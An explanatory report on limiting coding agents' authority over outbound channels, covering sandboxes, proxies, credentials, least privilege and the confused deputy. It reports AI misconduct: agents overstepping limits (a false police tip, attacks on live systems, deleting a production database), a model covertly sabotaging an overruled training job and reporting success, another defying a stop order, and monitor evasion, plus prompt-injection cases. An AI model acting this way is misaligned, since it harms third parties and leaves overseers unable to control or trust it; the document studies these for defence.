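# Least-Authority Design for Coding Agents with Outbound Channels

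## Coding agents, sandboxes and outbound channels

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs code in a loop, choosing each step through tool calls. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads and edits files and runs programs until it reports the task finished. Much of this work stays on one machine, where a sandbox can contain it. A sandbox is an environment, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, that limits which files and networks a program can reach. But software work also involves downloading packages, publishing code and writing to colleagues. An outbound channel is any route by which an agent's actions have an effect or deliver data outside its sandbox. Least-authority design limits the agent's power over each channel to what its task requires.

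Suppose a company's software has stopped building. The code is in a private repository, a versioned store of files that only the company can open. The repository also holds customer records used by the tests and an access token, a string that lets anyone who presents it act on every repository in the company's account at its code host. A developer asks a coding agent to repair the build. The agent has to fetch packages from a public registry, push a branch containing the fix, upload the test log to an outside log storage service, and email the release manager. A human engineer would do all four without much thought and would know, without being told, to keep the customer records out of the email.

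### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles a request. A program on the developer's machine assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool call, such as running a shell command, the program executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns an answer with no tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

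For the failing build, the first call would run the build and return an error message. The next would open the files named in the error. Anthropic has a similar example in its developer documentation, in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the source file and the test file, edits the source and runs the tests again, then reports that all three pass. This takes four turns, without further input from the user.

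The loop handles a call that sends an email the same way as one that lists a directory, unless someone has added a check such as a user approval prompt. GitHub's *The agent loop* calls the program's role in Copilot CLI "purely mechanical": the model requests tools, the program runs them, and the model determines when to stop. In the unattended "autopilot" mode, if the model stops without marking the task complete, the program inserts a message telling it to continue and to settle open questions by making decisions. This is reasonable when an agent has stalled, but less so when it has stopped because it is unsure whether it may send something.

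Everything the agent reads also accumulates in the prompt. A customer record that appeared in the third tool call is still there at the thirtieth, when the model composes the email. When the prompt nears the model's size limit, the program replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in this step, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the program adds to every request. An instruction at the start of the session to keep customer data private is therefore a fairly weak control, even when nobody is trying to defeat it.

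### What a sandbox restricts

According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can by default write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any folders the user has added. The operating system enforces this limit (through Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux), so it does not depend on the model remembering anything. The limit also covers every process the command starts, so a script inside a downloaded package runs under the same restrictions as the command that installed it. However, the command can by default read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the user lists those files for protection.

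An agent can get around a sandbox that restricts only files or only the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret file it can read, while one with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox and regain network access.

The sandbox also covers only part of what the agent can do. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and applies only to shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. Add-on tools that run on the user's machine through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software, have the user's full access. Bolin reports the same arrangement in Codex, whose sandbox applies to its shell tool and leaves MCP tools to enforce their own guardrails. In the build example, a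 developer could turn on the sandbox to confine every shell command, but an email tool could still run outside it. Confining everything within one boundary requires running the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine.

The model may also retry a shell command outside Claude Code's sandbox if the command fails inside it. The user's settings determine who approves the retry, and in the most permissive mode nobody does. A stricter setting disables these retries.

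### The outbound proxy and the credential

An agent in a sandbox with no network access cannot fetch packages. The usual compromise is an outbound proxy, a program between the sandbox and the network that passes, changes or refuses each request. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command cannot reach the network directly. On Linux it runs in a separate network space with no connection to the user's network, and on macOS the operating system by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox so that sandboxed commands cannot change its rules. It compares the hostname of each connection with a list of permitted domains, which starts empty.

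By default, this proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it can detect that a command is contacting the package registry but cannot inspect what the command sends there.

Many services require a credential as well as a connection. A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or token, that a service accepts as proof of who is asking. The code host in the example cannot tell whether the developer, the agent or a thief presented the token, so it treats them all alike. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, notes that agents authenticate with such keys and tokens. Attackers can steal them when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them badly. A token stored in a repository that an agent reads in full is badly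 protected.

### The channels

A coding agent is likely to meet these outbound channels:

- Web requests, to download a package or read a page. Even a request that only reads something transmits an address, and a program can pack data into the address.
- Email and other messages to people.
- Web forms, such as the comment box on an issue tracker, which the agent often submits under the user's own login.
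- File uploads, for instance of logs, reports or screenshots.
- Code pushes, which send changes to a code host where colleagues and automated systems pick them up.
- Connectors, which link the agent to another service such as a calendar, a database or a chat system, often through MCP.

These channels overlap, which makes rules harder to write. An upload is usually a web request, and so is an email if a script sends it through a mail service's web interface. A rule that governs the agent's email tool doesn't cover that script. Connectors add a further difficulty because one that runs on someone else's server can change its behaviour after the user has approved it, as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out.

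### Why an outbound act is different

If an agent deletes the wrong folder inside its sandbox, the developer can usually restore it from version control, and if it ruins a temporary container, the developer can discard it. Work that nobody saved elsewhere is lost, but the damage from local mistakes falls on the person who took the risk, and that person can make whatever repairs are possible.

An outbound act reaches people who took no part in the decision, and it is usually hard to reverse. A release manager who reads that the build works may ship the product. Deleting a log of customer records from another company's server does not reveal who has already copied it. The company can replace a leaked token, but it can't undo what someone has already done with it. A few outbound acts are partly reversible. For example, a developer can delete a pushed branch, provided nobody has fetched it and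 no automated system has acted on it.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend a human checkpoint for actions where mistakes can be serious, including network egress (traffic leaving the system), system resets and the deletion of critical records. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) likewise lists sending an email and completing a purchase as steps for which its agents often ask for confirmation. The Centre and its partners also recommend rollback mechanisms, which are worth having but restore only the organisation's own systems.

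A data leak can also be hard to detect afterwards. Anthropic observes that if misleading text has led an agent to send data out through a tool it was allowed to use, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts agent risks by where the harmful action originates. In user misuse, the person directing the agent asks for something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. In model misbehaviour, the agent does harm that nobody requested. The third source is an outside attacker who reaches the agent through the files, tools or networks it uses.

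The Australian-led guidance illustrates the first of these with a scenario in which an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. For harm that nobody requested, the guidance gives the example of an agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime, and which disables security updates because they force restarts. Anthropic reports real cases, including Claude models that escaped a sandbox to complete a task. It adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

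Prompt injection is an attack specific to language models, in which an outsider places text in an agent's input to steer it towards the outsider's goals instead of the user's. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an agent to answer the overnight email. One message contains text crafted to make the agent find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. In the build example, the same kind of text could be in a package's installation notes.

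Filtering such text out is difficult because agents are supposed to pick up instructions as they work. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that tool documentation is meant to change an agent's behaviour, since the agent has to learn how to use the tool. Training helps. Anthropic reports that on one prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, since superseded, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. Those rates may still be high enough for an attacker who can leave text where thousands of agents will read it.

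An outside attack can also reach the agent through its user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup. The prompt included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an external address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the user had typed the instruction, the model had nothing suspicious to detect. According to Anthropic, blocking the outgoing request and putting a file boundary around the credentials would have stopped the attack.

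The main attraction of limiting authority is that it restricts what an agent can do regardless of why the agent tries, so it applies to misuse, misbehaviour and attack alike. Anthropic points out that no user, inventive model or attacker can extract credentials from a sandbox if the credentials never enter it. The drawback is that the limit also allows harmful acts that fall within it.

### The principle of least privilege

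The idea is much older than language models. In their 1975 tutorial paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting stored information. One of them, least privilege, holds that every program and user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They compared it to the military rule of "need-to-know".

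"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" gives reasons for least privilege that suit coding agents rather well. The main one is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse less likely, because fewer privileges are in circulation, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. The paper describes its design principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that breaks one should be reviewed carefully but may be fine. Least authority is stricter than least privilege because it also counts the effects a program can cause through other programs.

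The 1975 formulation is hard to apply to agents because it depends on knowing what "the job" is. The author of a payroll program knows its job in advance, but an agent gets a new job with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to comment on a particular GitLab issue that the work is done. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a different set of privileges, and by then its prompt contains text that a stranger may have written.

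For the failing build, the easy option is to run the agent under the developer's own account. It can then read everything the developer can, send any message to anyone from the developer's mailbox, and use the token on every repository the company has. The job only requires downloads from one registry, changes to one branch, one file delivered to one service and one message to one person. The agent will never need most of the extra access, and removing that access doesn't interfere with the task. The test log is harder to handle because a test that fails on a customer record may well print the record, so uploading the right file to the right place can still leak customer data.

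## Misjudged unilateral actions: what they are and how often they occur

A misjudged unilateral action is a harmful act that nobody requested and no attacker induced. The agent chooses it because it misreads the situation or its mandate. For example, the agent repairing the build might find that a test fails because a customer's record contains an impossible date of birth, then email the customer with the record attached to ask for a correction.

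An agent misreads the situation when it gets the facts wrong, for example by mistaking a real customer for invented test data. It misreads its mandate when it has the facts right but assumes the user has authorised more than they have, for example that permission to repair the build includes correcting the data. Both kinds of error appeared in Anthropic's review of security tests in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. The company described "biased reasoning", in which Claude ignored or explained away signs that it was on the real internet, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

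*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a public case in which an autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. An agent with no means of publishing could still have written the attack, but it could not have made it public.

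### Neighbouring failures

An action prompted by an outsider's text is the result of a prompt injection only if the outsider meant to steer the agent. Suppose a package's installation notes ask anyone whose build fails to send the complete log to the package's maintainers, and the agent emails them a log containing customer records. This is a misjudgement because the maintainers wrote the notes for human readers and only wanted a bug report, and a careful engineer would have removed the records first. If the maintainers had written the notes to harvest logs, the same email would be the result of an attack.

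Lynch and colleagues use the term "harmful compliance" for cases where an agent obeys a bad instruction and the user wants the harmful act. In one of their simulations, a founder who is closing down his startup gets GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, to remove a payment to himself from a company file, and the blame is mostly his. Vague requests are harder to classify. A developer might tell an agent to "let everyone affected know" once the build works, and the agent might write to every customer in the test data. The developer asked for a message, but the agent chose the audience and misjudged it, since the developer almost certainly meant colleagues.

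A coding error occurs when the agent's program does something the agent did not plan, such as uploading the same log four thousand times because of a faulty loop. Test suites produce borderline cases. For example, an agent might run tests that send real emails because a configuration file points to the company's live mail server. This is an ordinary mistake if the agent never opened the file, but a misjudgement if it had read the file earlier and so had the server's address in its prompt when it ran the tests.

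Limiting an agent's authority works whatever the cause of its misbehaviour. These distinctions matter more for counting incidents, because studies categorise them differently.

### The Philadelphia tip of 18 July 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, invented example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then carried them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send the Philadelphia Police Department tips about unsolved killings. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model filled in the tip form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page.

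The page gave no description of the killer. The message also asked the police to get in touch, although the model had left the name and contact fields blank. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports these details and the test's rules. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything "destructive", but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

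Read literally, these rules did not forbid an anonymous tip, unless the model classed a false lead in a murder case as destructive. The gap is obvious in hindsight, but a list of forbidden acts covers only the harms its writer foresees, and the rest depends on the model's judgement. The case is also close to one of obeying a bad instruction, because Anthropic had told the model to perform tasks on live pages that nobody had chosen, though nobody had told it to invent a witness.

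Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say they learned of it on 7 October, but Anthropic says 8 October. The department then found the message in its records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached homicide investigators. Officials have not explained why it was marked as spam. The police saw no sign of a breach but called the delay "unacceptable". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), they also said their safeguards did not "diminish the seriousness" of an AI system posing as a person with knowledge of a homicide.

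Anthropic shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that the company has built tools that blocked every disclosed case in trials. It also reports that the company acknowledged that alignment training alone is not yet enough, at least in the short term. The model's developer thus responded to a misjudged act mainly by removing the channel. Most businesses could not do the same with agents that need the internet for their daily work.

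The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In the others, Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get past limits in their web tool. One model also submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026).

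Anthropic judges that all of these cases had "minimal real-world impact". It attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. That explanation fits the paid data case well but the tip poorly, since no obstacle stood in the model's way. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content when it wrote the tip and was not trying to mislead anyone. If so, the model mistook a live police form for a practice exercise, and an instruction to respect restrictions would not have helped.

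### The AI Security Institute's incident

A more serious case occurred a week later at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data, and had not set out to study misbehaviour. It ran seven models on the ranges for a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI catalogued 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July.

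Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19, in 9 of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 44 runs, across five models, produced none. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainers. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

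AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, which is also why most coding agents have it. The agents did not break out of their sandbox. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities. Its security staff noticed unusual outgoing traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. They found the traffic after the fact through general monitoring, because nobody had built real-time monitoring for the evaluation.

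The test was partly to blame. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI also never told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with alignment training did not need the instruction. But the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents acted the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. It is uncertain whether they misread the situation or what they were authorized to do. AISI could not establish when an agent understood that its targets were real, and its analysis so far gives "a mixed picture".

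The actions occurred in ten of 122 runs (8%) and in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. Neither percentage is an estimate for ordinary use, where the filters are on and fewer tasks look impossible. The 19 actions were also not independent. AISI traces most of them to one sustained line of activity by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left in public.

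### Models that object to their work

Lynch and colleagues designed fictional workplaces to elicit problematic behavior from models. They ran the tests with Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one model simulates the scenario for the model being tested. They ran each model 20 times per scenario and used GPT-5.5 to classify the results.

In one scenario, an agent manages training jobs at an AI company. It has objected on ethical grounds to an experiment that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection, but the project lead has overruled it, restricted its right to post in the team's discussion channel and queued the job. In the transcript the researchers present in most detail, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a data file with zeros, so the job ran normally but changed nothing, and then reported success. It admitted the swap only when the lead asked pointed questions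 about the run.

Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of its 20 runs, and 11 of those interventions were covert. The other eleven models each intervened in 2 to 13 runs, typically by putting the job on hold or changing its files. They nearly always told the team, and only one act across their 220 runs was covert. Telling the team makes the damage much easier to repair, but the agent has still overridden a decision that belonged to someone else.

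In the startup scenario, the founder has the agent use an outbound channel to send investors a final payout figure that the company's lawyer has not approved. In some runs, GPT-5.5 helped him conceal the missing money. In another run, it sent his notice, then found stronger evidence of fraud and passed information from his laptop to the lawyer. After he told it to stop taking actions, it wrote to the investors anyway, warning them not to rely on the notice.

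The agent knows only what is on one laptop, and an email accusing a client of fraud cannot be undone if the accusation is wrong. Although many readers will sympathise with the warning, Lynch and colleagues conclude that refusing further help is safer. They find the same answer in the behaviour rules that OpenAI and Anthropic have published for their models, which allow a model to decline or raise concerns but not to act as an enforcer. By that standard, the model misjudged what it was authorised to do, even if it interpreted the accounts correctly.

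Scenarios of this kind establish that a behaviour is possible, but these frequencies are weak evidence of how often it occurs in real offices. The researchers searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models, so a low count may only mean that they never found the version that would make that model fail. Twenty runs is also a small sample, and a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. In 12 of its 20 runs of the training scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked that it might be in a test. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) raised similar doubts about another of Anthropic's scenarios, in which Claude defied a fictional version of the company's chief executive and helped an employee blow the whistle.

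### Rates outside constructed scenarios

The best figures for real programming work come from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), published by the research organisation Transluce. Zhang's team used a language model to grade about 8,600 coding sessions for monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens the monitoring or review of its work without permission, and overselling, in which it makes misleading claims of success. In SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions, the team found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% and severe overselling in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%.

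The severe cases include agents merging code into a project's main branch without authorisation, which is a misjudged unilateral action through a channel that many coding agents have. Others, such as quietly disabling a test, need not reach anyone outside, so the share of sessions with an unauthorised outbound act is probably well below 2%. The gap between the two collections suggests that the rate depends heavily on who is using the agent and for what.

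The most severe actions are much rarer, though the rate depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found four break-ins to outside systems and nothing else as severe, a rate of fewer than one in 100 million. But most of those transcripts contained no sign of internet access, and only 9.2 million merited a closer look. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have been online and found three of the four incidents, or one in 47,000. The last figure is more relevant to a developer whose agent is online all day, even though security tests are an unusual kind of work.

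Test results may also be too pessimistic. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in comparable real use when they met a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose, whether correctly or not, changed the results substantially. A model that guesses the wrong purpose may be solving a different problem from the one the testers set. The finding is reassuring about situations that occur often enough in real use to compare, but less informative about rare ones, such as a murder tip form that an agent may meet only once.

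### Many runs of one model

Even a very low rate of harmful misjudgements matters to a company that runs agents all day. If each run has a probability p of a harmful misjudgement and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1%, that chance is about 10% over 100 runs, 63% over 1,000, and nearly 100% over 10,000. To keep the risk over 1,000 runs to 1%, p would have to be about one in 100,000.

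Testing can't easily confirm rates that low. An agent with a 0.1% failure rate has about a 90% chance of completing 100 trial runs without a failure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 runs with no failures. Showing that it is below 0.001% takes about 300,000. Those runs would also have to resemble the real work, including its unusual cases.

The formula assumes that errors in different runs are independent. Copies of one model violate that assumption because they share the same training and tend to misread the same things. Suppose an agent errs only on tasks whose files contain a customer's email address, which make up one task in a hundred, and that it errs in one in ten runs on those tasks. The average error rate is still 0.1%. If 1,000 copies work on 1,000 unrelated tasks, the chance of at least one error is still 63%. If all 1,000 work on the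 same task, there is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance that about a hundred copies make the same mistake. The expected number of errors is one in both cases. Correlation makes it less likely that anything goes wrong, but many more copies err when something does. A single misleading line in a popular package's notes could expose every copy to the same mistake at once.

Shared errors also weaken the safeguard of having a second copy of a model check the first. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order on ethical grounds. The correct label was always "non-compliant", but the models were told that transcripts with this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models. Claude models with extended reasoning enabled gave the wrong label in 62 to 86% of calls, compared with 1 to 14% for four models from other companies.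 When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, Claude Mythos Preview's errors fell from 86% to 17%. The results suggest that a model is a poor judge of actions based on its own values, but they aren't a fair ranking of companies because the researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models hold strongly.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described a related problem among people in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each forms an honest but imperfect estimate of its value. The step happens if any one of them thinks it worthwhile. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates a dangerous virus. Most think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. The outcome depends on whoever has the most optimistic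 estimate, so the step happens more often than it should even when everyone means well.

The risk of a wrong approval rises quickly with the number of people who can approve a step. Suppose the step's true value is one unit below zero, and each person's estimate varies around the truth with a standard deviation of one unit. A single person will wrongly approve it 16% of the time. If five people judge independently, at least one will approve it 58% of the time, and with ten people this rises to 82%.

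Ten agents that maintain the same software face the unilateralist's curse if each can publish a warning about an apparent security flaw. Agents on unrelated tasks don't face this exact problem, because each has its own choices to make. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people who face the curse defer to the group, for example by discussing the step first or acting only as a majority would. Ten copies of one model are less exposed to the curse than ten people because their estimates vary less, but for the same reason a vote among them adds little. A person or a model from another developer would give a better second opinion. The company could also let only one of the ten agents publish. If the agents judged independently, this would reduce the chance of a mistaken warning from 82% to 16%.

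## Permission, authority and the confused deputy

Taking the publishing tool away from nine of ten agents does not stop them from publishing if they can still write to a file that the tenth agent posts every evening. In the terms of Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained*, the nine have lost the permission to publish but still have the authority. A program's permissions are the actions it may perform directly on the things it can access. Its authority is all the effects it can cause, directly or through permitted interactions with other programs.

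In Miller and Shapiro's example, a program called Alice has permission to read a system's password file, but a program called Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without the permission, and neither has broken a rule. The security researcher Alan Karp offers a more familiar case in Nicol's *Permity* (2026), a mailing-list thread about these two words. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a site's home page. The server shows the file's contents to every visitor, so it is not a safe place for secrets, even though the permissions alone might suggest that it is. Karp adds that a program's authority can change while its permissions stay the same, because its authority depends on how the programs it calls behave.

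The agent repairing the build has the same kind of indirect reach. Suppose the company's build server automatically runs the code in every new branch and also holds the keys for releasing the product. The agent has only one permission, to write to one branch. But its authority includes whatever the build server will do when it runs that branch's code, which may well include releasing the product. Miller and Shapiro say it is unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege means least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous.

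### Two ways to copy a file

Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that do the same job:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt`
- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` copies the contents of foo.txt into bar.txt. The shell (the program that interprets typed commands) passes `cp` the two file names as text, and `cp` must then find and open the files itself. Since the user could name any file, `cp` needs to be able to read and write every file that the user can. The least authority `cp` can work with is therefore all of the user's authority over the file system. More careful programming inside `cp` would not change this, because the requirement comes from the files being passed by name.

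In the `cat` command, the shell opens both files, then passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are numbers that stand for open files and that only this process can use. An ordinary Unix system runs `cat` with all the user's authority, but `cat` needs only the two descriptors. An operating system could remove the rest of that authority and the copy would still succeed.

An email tool that accepts any address as text resembles `cp`, because it must be able to write to everyone in order to write to whomever the agent names. If the developer fixes the release manager's address before the agent starts, so that the agent supplies only the message, the tool resembles `cat`. Deriving a weaker tool from a stronger one is called attenuation. Here, someone has to know beforehand what the agent will need to reach, which is easy for one email to a release manager but much harder for the packages that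 a broken build might need.

### Bounding authority

Nobody can predict everything a set of programs will do, so an analyst usually settles for an upper bound on their authority. Miller and Shapiro describe two kinds of bound. One, the arrangement-only bound, uses only the current permissions. The analyst draws each program as a point and each permission as an arrow, then follows the arrows outwards from the agent. The method assumes that every program along the way will pass on whatever it can, so the agent might affect anything the arrows reach, but it can't affect anything else.

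A partially behavioural bound also takes into account what some of those programs actually do. If the analyst can establish from a program's code that it never produces a certain effect, that effect drops out. The results nest:

actual authority ⊆ behavioural bound ⊆ arrangement-only bound

Suppose the agent can call a mail program that can reach the whole internet. Judging by the arrangement alone, the agent might email anyone. If the mail program is thirty lines long and always sends to the release manager, the behavioural bound is one recipient. That bound is only as reliable as the analyst's reading of the code, and it lapses when someone updates the program. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of these ideas for a small programming language. Even specialists have trouble with the distinction. In the *Permity*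 thread, Miller complains that his colleagues keep describing authority as what a program can reach, when reachability gives only the outer limit.

The model is the part of a coding agent whose behaviour an analyst can least rely on. No one can inspect a model and conclude that it will never send a customer record to a stranger. It is safer to assume that the model may do anything its permissions allow, and to reason about the behaviour of only the small, ordinary programs around it, such as the mail program or the outbound proxy. Miller and Shapiro report that designers of earlier systems used simple programs in this way to limit complex ones they didn't trust. If the intermediary is itself a language model, as when one agent delegates to another, the analyst has to fall back on the arrangement-only bound.

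### Hardy's compiler

A program can also have the right amount of authority and use it for the wrong purpose. The standard example is in Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's optional debugging output. Tymshare's programmers also made the compiler record which language features people used, in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To make this possible, they gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. The company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in the same directory. A user learned that name and gave it as the destination for his debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had a license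 for SYSX and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler used its licence to write statistics, and it was supposed to use the user's authority to write debugging output. The user's authority did not cover the billing file, but the compiler had no way to tell the operating system which authority it meant to use, and the operating system opened the file because the licence was sufficient. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy.

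Having the compiler check file names would be an unreliable repair. Refusing every file outside the user's own directory would block people who have good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing every name in SYSX could block someone with legitimate access to that directory, and the code for debugging output was written before the name "SYSX" existed. Refusing only (SYSX)BILL would leave other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected, and a programmer would have to revise the compiler whenever someone added another. Hardy points out that the code was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong when someone granted the licence. A list of addresses that an agent must not email has much the same weakness, since a new customer or mailing list can make it wrong even if nobody changes the agent.

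As a better fix, Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", stating for each request which of its two authorities it was using. A request to open the billing file on the user's authority would then fail, as it should. However, some applications needed more than two hats, and the idea did not extend in any obvious way to the system's kinds of authority that had nothing to do with files. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and at Hardy's last count they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

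He prefers to solve this with capabilities, unforgeable references that both designate a thing and authorise its use. Whoever installs the compiler gives it a capability for the statistics file, and whoever runs it supplies one for the debugging output file. The compiler writes each kind of output using the capability it received for that purpose and never handles a file name. A user who can't write to the billing file has no capability for it, and so can't give one to the compiler.

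Narrowing the licence to cover only the statistics file would have protected the billing records, but a user could still have destroyed the statistics by typing (SYSX)STAT. Karp, replying to Miller's *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), another mailing-list thread, defines a confused deputy as one that "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else". He says more generally that least privilege solves other problems but not this one.

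Hardy claims that capability systems are smaller than conventional ones and perform very well. This deserves some caution, because he worked for the company behind KeyKOS, an operating system built on capabilities. He has less to gain from his observation that some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. Most capability designs for coding agents will be mixtures of this kind, because the agents run on conventional operating systems and log in to services with tokens.

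### Ambient authority and the PocketOS deletion

*Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, calls authority ambient when a program exercises it without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world where doors have no keys and open for anyone entitled to enter. Under Unix file permissions, for example, a program asks for a file by name without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. The program can therefore use any file its account is permitted to use just by naming it, even if nobody provided access for that purpose.

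On 24 April 2026, ambient authority contributed to the temporary loss of a production database at PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A coding agent (Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it in a single request that deleted a volume holding the production data. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

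Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. When Crane demanded an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. A model composes such explanations afterwards, so they are weak evidence of why it acted. The token and the request are better established, because Railway confirms both.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be restricted at all and that its website gave no warning of this. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that the token involved covered the whole account. He concedes that the token creation process did not make this choice obvious. But the narrower tokens he lists restrict where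 the holder can act, not which operations it can perform. Even a narrower token created to manage production domains could presumably still have deleted the production volume. Only a separate login route, meant for outside applications, offered more detailed permissions.

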